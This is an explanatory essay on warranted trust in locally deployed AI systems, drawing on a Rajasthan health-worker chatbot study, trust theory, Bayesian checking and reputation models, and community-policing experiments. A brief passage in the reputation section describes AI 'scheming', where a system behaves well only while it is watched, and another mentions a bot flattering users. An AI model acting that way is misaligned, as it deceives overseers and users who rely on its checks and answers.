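# How an AI system deployed in a community can earn local trust

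## What warranted trust in a local AI system means

A local AI system serves the same village, clinic, neighbourhood or town for months. It may be a chatbot that health workers consult, a delivery robot in a hospital or an assistant that answers questions about council services. People use it repeatedly and talk to each other about it, so it acquires a reputation, deserved or not. Developers often want to raise trust so that more people will use their product. But more trust benefits users only where the system deserves it, because a village that trusts a bad system is worse off than one that ignores it.

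*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows most of what matters for warranted trust. Between May and August 2024, 20 village health workers in Rajasthan, India, could ask a chatbot questions on WhatsApp. The workers are volunteers with three to four weeks of initial training. The chatbot searched documents selected by doctors, and GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote an answer from the results. When the search found nothing, the chatbot replied that it did not know and passed the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise the workers.

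One worker used the bot in the home of an anaemic pregnant woman who wanted to know what to eat. The bot listed lentils, rice, egg and fish, and the worker passed the list on at once. This was an example of *reliance*, which is what a person does with a system's output, whether she acts on it, checks it or ignores it. *Trust* is the attitude behind the act, a willingness to depend on the system when its failure would do harm, here to a patient's health and probably to the worker's own standing in the village. *Reliability* is how often the bot is right, or does what it should, on the tasks people bring to it. Two doctors marked samples of the bot's answers before the launch and put its accuracy at 94% and 85%. Those figures only estimate its reliability in the field, where the workers asked their own questions.

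*Trustworthiness* includes reliability, but also the operator's honesty and regard for users' interests. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the system in the community and is accountable for it. Here, the operator was Khushi Baby, a non-governmental organisation that developed the bot with researchers at Microsoft.

*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong output, and passing on the list of foods would have been an example if the list had been harmful. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right output, as another worker did. She believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. The bot's correct answer was to recommend taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, but her supervisor sided with the old advice and she kept to it. Across a whole group of users, *calibration* is how closely their trust in a system matches its reliability, and *discrimination* is how much more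 often they accept its right answers than its wrong ones. A group can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly. If a bot is right nine times in ten and its users accept nine answers in ten at random, their trust matches its reliability, but they catch errors no better than chance.

### The grounds on which people trust

The idea of trust as a willingness comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party. They distinguished trust from prediction, since a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. They also distinguished it from cooperation,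 because people cooperate with those they distrust when someone powerful would punish a betrayal or when they have no alternative.

In this model, people judge a trustee by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, and it does not carry over to others. The bot in Rajasthan could explain contraceptive injections, but it failed three times to give one worker a list of the hospitals that offered free treatment under a government scheme. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether the trustee's actions match its words and by what credible third parties report. A newcomer hears such reports before she has dealt with the trustee herself, so Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most at the start and benevolence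 to matter more as the relationship goes on. They offered this as a proposition for others to test, and they were writing about trust between two people in an organisation.

A language model has abilities. Whether it can have benevolence or integrity is disputed, but people judge it on those qualities anyway. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review evidence that perceived performance and perceived morality both affect trust in AI, and that how much each matters depends on the system. Performance mattered more for a map application, while morality mattered more for autonomous drones that kill.

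### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise account of good and bad trust in AI. On this account, a person can trust a system only if she sees that a wrong answer could do harm, so a survey that asks about trust after a trivial task measures something else. Trust also has an object, which the paper calls a contract, meaning some stated or implied behaviour that the person expects the system to keep up. She trusts the system to keep a contract if she believes it is able to and accepts vulnerability to its actions. The same worker may trust a bot to get vaccine dates right and distrust it to keep a question about domestic violence private, so there is no single answer to whether she trusts the bot.

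Trust is *warranted*, in their account, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so her trust may turn out to be well placed. But if someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, she would trust it just as much, so her trust was unwarranted even before the change. Warranted trust therefore differs from calibrated trust, which only has to match the system's trustworthiness and can do so by luck. The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change the system's actual trustworthiness, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

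A small extension of that experiment gives a test for single features, such as a friendly name or an explanation. Write T(f, r) for the trust people place in a system of reliability r, with the feature present (f = 1) or absent (f = 0). The feature's effect on trust is

T(1, r) − T(0, r),

and the test compares this effect in a reliable system and an unreliable one. If the feature raises trust just as much in the unreliable system, the extra trust is *manipulated trust*: trust produced by features that would work equally well if the system were unreliable. If the gain disappears when reliability falls, the feature gives people real information. Many features will land in between.

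A feature can invite trust without being evidence that the system is reliable, even when nobody intends to deceive. The bot's display name on WhatsApp meant "a female friend of ASHAs", ASHA being the workers' official title. The designers chose a female identity because users would have been embarrassed to discuss pregnancy with a man. That was a good reason, but a bot that got every dosage wrong could have the same name. The workers also liked that the bot sometimes said it didn't know an answer, which is harder to judge. These replies are evidence of reliability if they come where the bot would otherwise have made a mistake. A bot that gave them at random would seem just as modest, at least until users began to check.

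A recent experiment shows how the test works on real data. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight AI answers to science and mathematics entrance-exam problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's raw reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The right and wrong answers stand in for a reliable and an unreliable system.

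| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and raw reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by five percentage points, which the test counts as manipulated trust, but it raised acceptance of right answers by fourteen. Only the two-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, each percentage is based on fewer than a hundred judgements, so a five-point difference is about five judgements.

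### What a local setting adds

Participants in a laboratory judge an AI system alone, but people in a community may discuss its answers with each other. In Rajasthan, one worker played the bot's spoken answer about protecting newborns from heat to 16 or 17 colleagues, and workers outside the study sent in questions through participants. Such discussion can expose errors that no single user would notice. It can also mislead, because people who have all heard the same answer have only one piece of evidence, however firmly they agree about it.

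People in a village may also have no one else to ask. Each nurse-midwife covered several villages, the workers usually met theirs once a week, and some workers had been scolded for not knowing basic facts. Heavy use of a chatbot is then weak evidence of trust, for the reason Mayer and colleagues gave about cooperation. Poor alternatives can also raise trust. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) uses the term "deferred trust" for a shift towards AI among people who distrust the humans available to them. The workers told Ramjee and colleagues that if the bot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, they would lean towards the bot, partly because they had seen nurse-midwives make mistakes. Seeing those mistakes would push them towards a bot whether it was good or bad.

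The operator's power also matters. Khushi Baby, the operator, had supplied the workers' phones, paid for their mobile data and monitored their use of earlier data-collection apps. A few workers kept sensitive questions from the bot because they suspected the organisation of reading them. Its staff and the researchers did monitor questions and answers throughout, to check quality, although the supervisors did not see the conversations. The workers' distrust was therefore at least partly warranted on the contract of privacy, while their trust in the medical answers may have been warranted as well.

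Finally, people may have *borrowed trust* in a system, which comes from their trust in the person or institution that introduced it. The bot's first messages named Khushi Baby and the state health ministry as partners, and one worker explained her confidence by saying that "whatever the government says is correct." *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on misplaced trust, describes a patient who trusts an excellent doctor merely because the doctor is a distant friend of his sister-in-law. He gets good treatment, but the same habit would lead him to trust a charlatan with the same connection.

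Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in a system's developer outside their model. They class it as trust between people, by proxy, and hold that the question of warrant is ill-defined there. For a local system that leaves out too much, since new users may have little to go on except their trust in whoever vouches for it. The causal question still makes sense when applied to the whole chain of trust: would the person or institution vouching for the system withdraw support if it got worse, and would the users hear of it? In Rajasthan the first link was sound because the team launched the bot only after testing its accuracy and getting approval from local officials. But the worker's reason for trusting the bot would have applied to any bot with the government's name on it, and the government was not always correct. Three of the bot's wrong answers in a pilot came from discrepancies in government-approved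 documents, such as inconsistent dosages.

Trust in a local system has at least three possible objects: the system itself, its developers, and whoever vouches for it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates the first two, and also separates trust in competence from trust in motives. Users do not always distinguish the three objects. One worker typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she believed that the man who had introduced her to the bot was writing its replies.

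### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers would object to speaking of trust in an AI system at all. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. A thief may rely on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, but he does not trust her to leave in the way that a chronically ill man trusts the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years. According to the philosophers Hatherley draws on, the patient counts on the doctor's goodwill, or on her taking his interests as a reason to act, and software has no motives. Hatherley's second argument concerns responsibility. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on an obligation and deserves blame for neglecting it, but when an AI system misses a diagnosis, people look to blame the designer, the clinician or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but never trustworthy.

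The key premise is that trust requires motives in the trustee. Some philosophers reject it and treat trust as a rational expectation of performance. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes one version of this view, in which a user first relies on a system while monitoring it, and begins to trust it when they stop monitoring. That fits the health workers rather well. They tried the bot on questions they could already answer, checked its replies against handbooks and with supervisors, and gradually checked less.

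Zanotti and colleagues think this account leaves out too much, and they want a separate notion of trust in AI that also covers fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. They point to skin-cancer detectors that did well in testing but markedly worse on dark skin. This example gives their view limited support, because such a detector is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Opacity supports their view better, because when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a wrong diagnosis, its high average accuracy does not settle who is responsible for the error.

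Jacovi and colleagues defend using the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI and feel betrayed when it fails them, as they wouldn't if a stool broke. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence about how people think, but it doesn't settle whether they are mistaken. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) warns that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see machines as human.

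Researchers can measure trust without deciding what genuine trust is. They can observe whether people will depend on a system at some risk to themselves, and whether people accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones. But the question matters a good deal for responsibility. If Hatherley is right, benevolence and integrity belong to the operator alone, and so does the main burden of *trust repair*, meaning whatever a system or operator does to restore trust after a failure. A chatbot's apology then commits nobody to anything unless the operator stands behind it. Everett and colleagues also worry that calling a system trustworthy can shift responsibility from its developers onto the system.

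## What repeated use can teach people about reliability

Experience is the most direct way for people's trust in a system to depend on how trustworthy it is. A health worker who checks a bot's answers against a handbook doesn't have to rely on anyone else's opinion of the bot, and if the bot were worse, she would find more errors and trust it less. But she learns less from a run of right answers than she might expect.

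### What a clean record shows

Suppose she checks 20 answers and finds no errors. Before she started, she had no idea how good the bot was, so she considered every level of reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, combines that prior with a record of s right answers and f wrong ones to give a distribution called Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Its mean is

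(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

In her case the distribution is Beta(21, 1), with a mean of 21/22, or 0.955. This is also the probability she should give to the next answer being right. She can be 95% sure that the bot's reliability is above about 0.87. If one of the 20 answers had been wrong, the mean would be 0.91 and the lower bound 0.79.

The "rule of three" gives a similar bound without a prior. A system with error rate e passes n independent checks with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate at which a system would still pass all n checks 5% of the time is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty clean checks are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300.

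Few people will check 300 answers alone, but a community might. If 20 workers each check 20 different answers and nobody finds an error, the limit falls to 3/400, or 0.75%. Pooling also makes rare errors easier to find. If the bot is wrong once in a hundred answers, one worker with 20 checks has an 18% chance of finding an error, while the group has a 98% chance. But the workers also have to tell each other about the checks that found no error. Wrong answers are more interesting to talk about than right ones, and three stories about errors could come from 30 checks or from 3,000.

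People also learn more slowly than Bayes' rule prescribes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a simulated AI that was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. In each round, participants either accepted the AI's answer or gave their own, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers compared each change in that estimate with the Bayesian step,

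(outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + t),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is the weight of the person's prior, measured in imaginary past answers. A uniform prior has n₀ = 2. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. They had also seen the correct answer every time, which users in a village seldom do.

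Their beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, since they expect a rational user to start each unrelated task afresh. That seems too strict, because a system's skill at one task is often some evidence of its skill at another. Still, people who find a bot reliable on vaccine dates could trust its advice on contraception more than they should.

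### Testing a system on what one already knows

All these calculations assume that the checked answers are a random sample of the ones people will rely on. They rarely are, because the easiest answers to check are those the user already knows, and the health workers in Rajasthan began with questions they could already answer.

Imagine a system that is right on 99% of easy questions, which make up 80% of its use, and on 70% of hard ones, which make up the other 20%. Its overall reliability is

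0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.932.

Users who test the system only with questions they can answer themselves will see it get 99% right. They will then rely on it for hard questions, where it is wrong three times in ten and they can't tell. Hard questions produce 88% of its errors, none of which appear in these tests. Testing it with 300 easy questions would make matters worse, because users would become more certain of a figure that doesn't apply where they need help. Asking ten hard questions and checking the answers with a doctor would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one error.

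The example also assumes that the questions people find hard are the ones the system is likely to get wrong, but language models' failures are often less predictable. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models an AI that has the answers at scattered points and estimates those in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Users may know its average quality, but they can't see where the gaps are.

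Gans illustrates the result with a bridge made of two-metre and eight-metre spans in equal numbers. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Likewise, a random question is more likely to fall into a wide gap than a narrow one. An evaluation that gives each gap equal weight will therefore make the system look better than its users find it. Adding knowledge shrinks all the gaps but leaves them uneven. Users do much better if they can tell which answers are safe, but Gans shows that learning this from experience is slow when there are many kinds of question or when reliability varies sharply between similar ones.

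People use the answers they have seen from a model to guess how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed survey respondents how a language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about another. They used nearly 19,000 of these judgements to train a small model to predict how people generalise, then used its predictions to score how well eight language models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model at better than even odds, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence, because its right answers had led people to expect success on questions where it failed. The margin was small, 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, and all eight models are now old, but the cause of the failures is likely to persist in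 newer ones. One model in the study calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, which few people who had seen the first answer would have thought to test.

Seeing an AI tool make errors may not teach people which tasks it does badly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the tool less, but whether the errors came on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference. They may have judged the tool as a whole instead of working out which tasks it was good at.

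### Errors that stay hidden

A user who acts on a wrong answer may not find out that it was wrong. If a pregnant woman is still anaemic after following a bot's advice on diet, the advice is only one of many possible reasons. If people discover one error in five, a bot that is wrong 10% of the time will seem to be wrong 2% of the time. After a hundred answers with no discovered error, they can be fairly confident that the rate of discovered errors is below 3%, and so that the total error rate is below 15%.

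*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) compared annotated records of skilled and unskilled AI users. The skilled users had more failures overall, apparently because they attempted harder tasks, but the unskilled users had a higher rate of failures they did not visibly react to. Some may have noticed and said nothing, so this is indirect evidence that they missed the failures. Still, it suggests that an operator who counts complaints could overlook problems among the people the system serves worst and conclude that it works best for them.

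Pooling fails when users encounter the same errors. If the 400 checks by 20 workers cover only 40 distinct questions, and the bot answers each question the same way every time, the group effectively has 40 checks and a limit of 7.5%. The source used to check the bot can also contain the same mistakes. A worker in Rajasthan who checked the bot against a handbook based on the same inconsistent government documents would have found perfect agreement.

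A good average can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. If the system is right 99% of the time for most villagers but only 70% for the one in ten who speak a different dialect, the village's pooled record will show 96% accuracy. Speakers of that dialect would learn more about the system's reliability from each other than from the village as a whole.

### Experience that goes out of date

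An operator can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing its name or appearance. A user who has checked 300 answers and found no errors might put the chatbot's reliability at 99.7%. The operator then switches to a model that is right only 80% of the time, and the user finds four errors in her next 20 checks. If the operator doesn't tell her about the switch, she adds these checks to her old record and estimates 98.4%. If the operator tells her and she starts a new record, the same formula gives 77%.

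A more cautious user could allow for unannounced changes by giving old checks less weight. But if each old check counts for a tenth of a new one, 300 clean checks count as only 30, and an error rate of 10% becomes possible again. People who gave up on a bad system have the opposite problem, because they won't notice when a new model makes it good.

### Why people stop checking

People who have found a system reliable usually want to spend less time checking it. Zanotti and colleagues describe the view that trust begins when monitoring stops, which philosophers call "trust as anti-monitoring." Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, combine this view with the idea of warranted trust. In their account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic system in the best sense if its trustworthiness causes her to justifiably believe it is trustworthy, and she checks it less because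 of that belief.

A doctor who has used the system many times and learned its error patterns may meet this standard. A doctor who stopped checking because colleagues praised the system, or because it was pleasant to use, does not meet it, even though both doctors behave the same way. Ferrario and Loi also exclude a doctor who wants to check but isn't free to. In a busy clinic, an observer could easily mistake that doctor's lack of time for trust.

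Checking less can be sensible. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, to compare ways of dealing with a partner over many rounds. One strategy is to check every move until the partner has cooperated for enough rounds, then check only occasionally. If checking is burdensome enough, this strategy can outcompete tit-for-tat, which checks every round and copies the partner's last move. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) also finds that this kind of trust can evolve, even though a partner may exploit it once the regular checks stop.

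A user who stops checking an AI system's answers also stops learning how reliable it is. Suppose an undetected error is 50 times as bad for her as the effort of checking an answer. If she considers only the answer in front of her, she will check it as long as she thinks the chance of an error is above 2%. If she starts with a uniform prior over the error rate and finds no errors, she will stop after about 48 checks, when an error rate of 6% is still compatible with what she has seen. If she instead keeps checking one answer in ten at random, she will eventually catch a bad system, but on average she will miss nine errors for each one she catches.

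It is uncertain whether people check a system less as they come to trust it. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, and found no detectable link between how much they trusted a chatbot and how often they said they double-checked it. The correlation was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). It was −0.12 without five respondents who had given the same answer to every item, so a weak link remains possible. Most respondents were young students in technical fields reporting on their own habits, and a single survey can't show how a person's checking changes over time.

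Studies that follow people for longer have produced different results. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves. Their use of AI for difficult problems rose from 50% to 74%, while their confidence in verifying the results fell from 86% to 68%. The paper interprets this as a drift towards overreliance, though some participants may have learned how hard checking is. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. Trust fell for 17% of them after immediate use and for 37% after extended use. A fall like this would be expected if their first impressions were too favourable.

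Checking also takes skill. A health worker who has asked a bot for every dosage for two years may no longer recognise a wrong one. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and that the longer ones examine whether people rely on AI appropriately, without establishing whether they can still judge for themselves.

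### When good behaviour is a strategy

A right answer counts as evidence of reliability because an unreliable system would have been less likely to give it. Similarly, an operator's behavior is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest operator would have behaved differently. Economists who study reputation have worked out when a dishonest operator would behave the same way as an honest one.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the classic model, in which a chain store faces one possible competitor in each of its markets, in sequence. If a competitor enters, the store can fight a price war, which costs it 1, or give way, which costs it nothing. If the competitor stays out, the store earns more than 1. When everyone knows these payoffs, threatening to fight deters nobody. The store will give way in the last market because there are no later competitors to deter,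 so fighting in the market before that gains it nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

Kreps and Wilson then add a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. A "weak" store, which prefers not to fight, now gains by imitating a strong one until near the end. Suppose a competitor gains ½ by entering unopposed and loses ½ in a price war, and the store has a one-in-ten chance of being strong. A weak store will then fight any competitor as long as at least five markets remain. Even if the chance is one in a thousand, competitors stay out while more than ten markets remain.

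Competitors can't learn which kind of store they face from fighting in those early markets, because weak and strong stores would both fight. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a strong store stays at one in ten, however many price wars they have seen. A user who counts an operator's honest months the same way as correct answers is making a mistake, because a dishonest operator with a long future ahead might have had the same record.

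The reputation in this model is for toughness, but the logic also applies to honesty. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies an adviser with uncertain motives who becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and describes when the adviser gains by exploiting that credibility. Kreps and Wilson keep the stakes the same in every round, so the incentive to protect a reputation depends on how many rounds are left. When stakes vary, it also depends on how much there is to gain in the current round. Suppose an operator earns 1 from each month of users' trust, has 40 months to go, and would lose all future trust if it deceived them once. Deceiving them would be worthwhile for a gain of 50 but not for a gain of 5. A council chatbot that has been honest about library opening hours has therefore given residents little evidence that it will be honest about a benefit the council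 would rather not pay.

The player could be the AI system itself rather than its operator. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* draws a parallel with "scheming", in which an AI system appears to share human goals during training but pursues different goals once people stop watching it closely. Passing a check would be poor evidence against scheming if the system could tell it was being checked.

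Reputations are also hard to keep when people see conduct only through noisy results. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that a player can't maintain a permanent reputation for behaviour that goes against its own short-term interest if others observe that behaviour imperfectly. In their model, a player deals with a long series of partners who can't see its actions and see only a signal that good conduct makes more likely. The partners think the player may be a type that always behaves well, but it is actually an ordinary player that would gain a little from each lapse.

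An example with invented numbers shows why an operator with a good reputation might become careless. Suppose a careful operator's bot is right 95% of the time and a careless operator's 85%, so a wrong answer is three times as likely from the careless operator. After seeing one error, users who were 99% sure that the operator was careful will still be 97% sure, while users who were 50% sure will drop to 25%. The better the reputation, the less trust the operator loses from a single lapse, which makes lapses tempting. But the losses add up, and if the operator is careless all the time, users who began 99% sure will be down to 50% after about 65 checked answers.

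If the partners could observe perfectly, a single lapse would reveal the player's type, and the fear of that could keep it honest forever. Cripps and colleagues show that when observation is noisy, the partners almost surely learn the player's type eventually. They don't show how long this takes, so users of a local system might be long gone by then. They also assume that the player's type never changes. They suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing people's uncertainty about whom they are dealing with. New managers or a new model could renew that uncertainty, which would make users' past experience less useful but give the operator a new reason to prove itself.

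### Whose interest keeps the system honest

If good conduct lasts only while it benefits the trusted party, users need to know why that party benefits. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that one person trusts another when she believes he has an interest in taking her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest" because the trusted person's own interests include hers.

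In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, a lieutenant colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant between audits for years, and the merchant always returns it with something extra. When the colonel learns that he is about to lose his post, he asks for the last loan back, and the merchant denies ever having received any money. The merchant had been reliable only because he expected more loans.

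For an AI system, it isn't obvious who corresponds to the merchant. A chatbot has no income or standing of its own to lose if a village stops using it. The company that made the underlying model may have millions of users and never notice. That leaves the operator, whose interest depends on who pays it and whether users can leave. An operator funded by a health ministry has a strong interest in its relationship with the ministry, which may see only how many questions people ask. Users with nobody else to consult can't punish bad service by leaving. A pilot project whose money runs out in three months resembles a store with few markets left, however sincere its staff.

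Hardin's critics object that interest is the wrong basis for trust. On the goodwill view that Hatherley draws on, a doctor who behaved well only to keep a patient's business would not deserve that patient's trust. An interest in keeping users can also differ from an interest in their welfare. If users can't detect errors, a bot that agrees with them may keep them coming back just as effectively as an accurate one, and its operator might profit from the flattery.

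An operator's interest in being honest and careful is probably strongest when it has a local reputation of its own. A clinic that treats the same families for decades has more to lose from a harmful answer than a distant company does, and its patients know where to complain. But this interest doesn't guarantee competence, and a clinic that cares deeply about its patients can still run a bot that gets dosages wrong.

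## Field experiments on community policing

Police officers deal with the same residents for months or years, and those residents talk to each other about them. Many police forces have tried to earn local trust, and researchers have tested some of these attempts by choosing at random which streets or people would receive them. Random choice makes those chosen and the rest alike at the start, so any later difference between them is probably due to the programme. These experiments show what happens to trust when an institution changes how it treats the people it serves, though none of them involved AI.

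### The theory of a virtuous circle

*Community policing* brings residents into police work through foot patrols, public meetings and hotlines. It often includes "problem-oriented policing", in which officers try to fix the conditions behind the crimes that residents complain about. The practice spread to police forces on six continents after a programme in Chicago in the 1990s seemed to improve relations between police and residents. *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime* (Blair, Weinstein and colleagues, 2021) reported the largest test of it, a set of experiments in six countries.

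The theory they tested starts from information. Residents know where crime happens and often who commits it, but telling the police has a cost. They may have to travel to a station, or they may fear revenge. Blair and colleagues describe residents as weighing these costs against what they expect the police to do, which amounts to a simple inequality. A resident reports a problem when

pB > C,

where C is the cost of reporting, B is the benefit to her if the police deal with the problem, and p is the chance that they will. If p is one in four, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost.

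Patrols and meetings lower C, because she now knows an officer she can talk to, and they may also raise her estimate of p. If she reports something and the police act on it, she has a reason to report again and to tell her neighbours. The police then learn more and prevent more crime, and trust grows with each round. Contact can start this cycle, but it continues only if the police respond to what people report. Where people expect nothing from the police, they keep quiet, so the police know less and achieve less, which confirms the low expectations.

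### Six countries

Earlier evidence came mostly from rich countries. Blair and colleagues found 43 randomised trials of parts of community policing, about three quarters of them from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Many showed less crime, but on balance a greater police presence did little to improve residents' opinion of the police.

The new experiments took place in Santa Catarina state in Brazil, Medellín in Colombia, Monrovia in Liberia, two districts of Punjab in Pakistan, Sorsogon province in the Philippines, and rural Uganda. In each place the local police designed a programme with the researchers, who then assigned areas at random to receive it or keep their existing policing. The programmes reached about 9 million people in 516 treated areas. Afterwards the researchers surveyed 18,382 citizens and 874 police officers. They had registered their joint analysis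 in advance, which prevented them from picking out favourable results later.

Opinions of the police improved by 0.051 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), enough to move someone from the middle of the untreated group to just above 52% of it. If the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7.5% of the time (P = 0.075). Residents were no more willing to report crimes or pass on tips, felt no safer, and were victims of crime about as often as before.

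Blair and colleagues say they can rule out an improvement in opinions of more than 0.080 standard deviations, but that figure is the smallest effect the study had a good chance of detecting. The same standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.005 to 0.107, so an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation is still possible, though that would be a small improvement for hundreds of public meetings.

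None of the six countries individually showed a clear change in any main outcome. The programmes also worked no better where residents initially trusted the police more or where crime was higher. But the sites differed greatly in how much of the programme reached people.

| Site | Length of programme | Residents who had heard of the meetings | Residents who had attended one | How often officers rotated |
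|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 7 months | 8% | 6% | no figure |
| Colombia | 12 months | 37% | 8% | every 15 months |
| Liberia | 11 months | 41% | 31% | no figure |
| Pakistan | 6 months | 5% | no figure | every month |
| Philippines | 17 months | 25% | 16% | every 6 months |
| Uganda | 13 months | 45% | 35% | every 17 months |

On a secondary measure, residents of two countries rated the police's intentions towards them more highly than before, by 0.760 standard deviations in Liberia and 1.321 in Pakistan. In the terms Mayer and colleagues used for trust within organisations, people saw more benevolence but no more ability. They also cooperated no more than before. That fits the inequality, because a resident who believes an officer means well may still doubt that he will do anything.

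The Liberian figure is plausible, since the programme there was highly visible. The figure from Pakistan is harder to explain, because it is a very large change for the average resident and only one in twenty had heard of the meetings. Officers in Pakistan also patrolled more on foot, at residents' request, which may explain some of the change.

### Why the police did not respond

Blair and colleagues questioned their own research teams, read transcripts of the meetings and interviewed the police to find out what had gone wrong. They identified three obstacles: weak commitment from police leaders, constant staff rotation, and a lack of resources to act on what residents told the police.

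The police leaders had volunteered for the study, so the researchers expected more cooperation than a typical programme would get. But in Uganda, senior officers put little political capital into the project and had limited ability to supervise local stations, so station chiefs could safely neglect it. In the Philippines, commanders told officers that murder, drugs and a local insurgency mattered more than the "local" issues people raised at meetings. In Pakistan, the law was part of the problem, because residents often raised domestic abuse, harassment and financial misconduct, which the police had no power to pursue on their own authority. According to records of the Pakistani meetings, the police followed up on fewer than 25% of the problems the forums had selected.

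Police rotation removed the people who had made the promises. The main police partner in the Philippines was promoted out of the province within weeks of the start, and only 54% of officers in the study area were still in the same post 11 months after the midpoint survey. Replacements often missed the training and had to get to know residents from scratch. In Pakistan, the average officer had a month to do this.

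Even willing officers often lacked the means to act. In the Ugandan study areas, one in ten police stations received a monthly fuel allowance, and the average station had one motorbike. A Pakistani officer described patrolling all night and then travelling to court in another city at his own expense. He thought it unfair to expect him to be punctual and pleasant at community meetings after that.

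This explanation is convincing, but the experiments did not test it. Nobody randomly assigned some areas to have their complaints resolved and others to have them ignored. Comparing countries doesn't help much either. The programmes in Pakistan and the Philippines included a formal procedure for solving residents' problems and those in Liberia and Uganda did not, yet all four failed on the main outcomes. Since the Pakistani police rarely carried out the procedure, this shows only that adopting one is not enough.

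Blair and colleagues found no sign that residents became angry when officials asked for their complaints and then did nothing, a possibility the researchers had planned for. Residents' opinions of the police and of what the police could do did not fall. Perhaps the residents had expected little, or perhaps most had never heard that anyone was asking for complaints.

### Whether the programmes were too short

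Defenders of community policing can reply that these experiments never really tried it. Chicago's programme ran for years, while these ran for 6 to 17 months. Officers in a well-known Philadelphia experiment walked their beats 16 hours a day, five days a week, but foot patrols barely increased in the six countries, and the Brazilian police did not hold meetings in 11 of the places assigned to have them. Blair and colleagues also raise the point about length, and accept that police culture may take longer to change.

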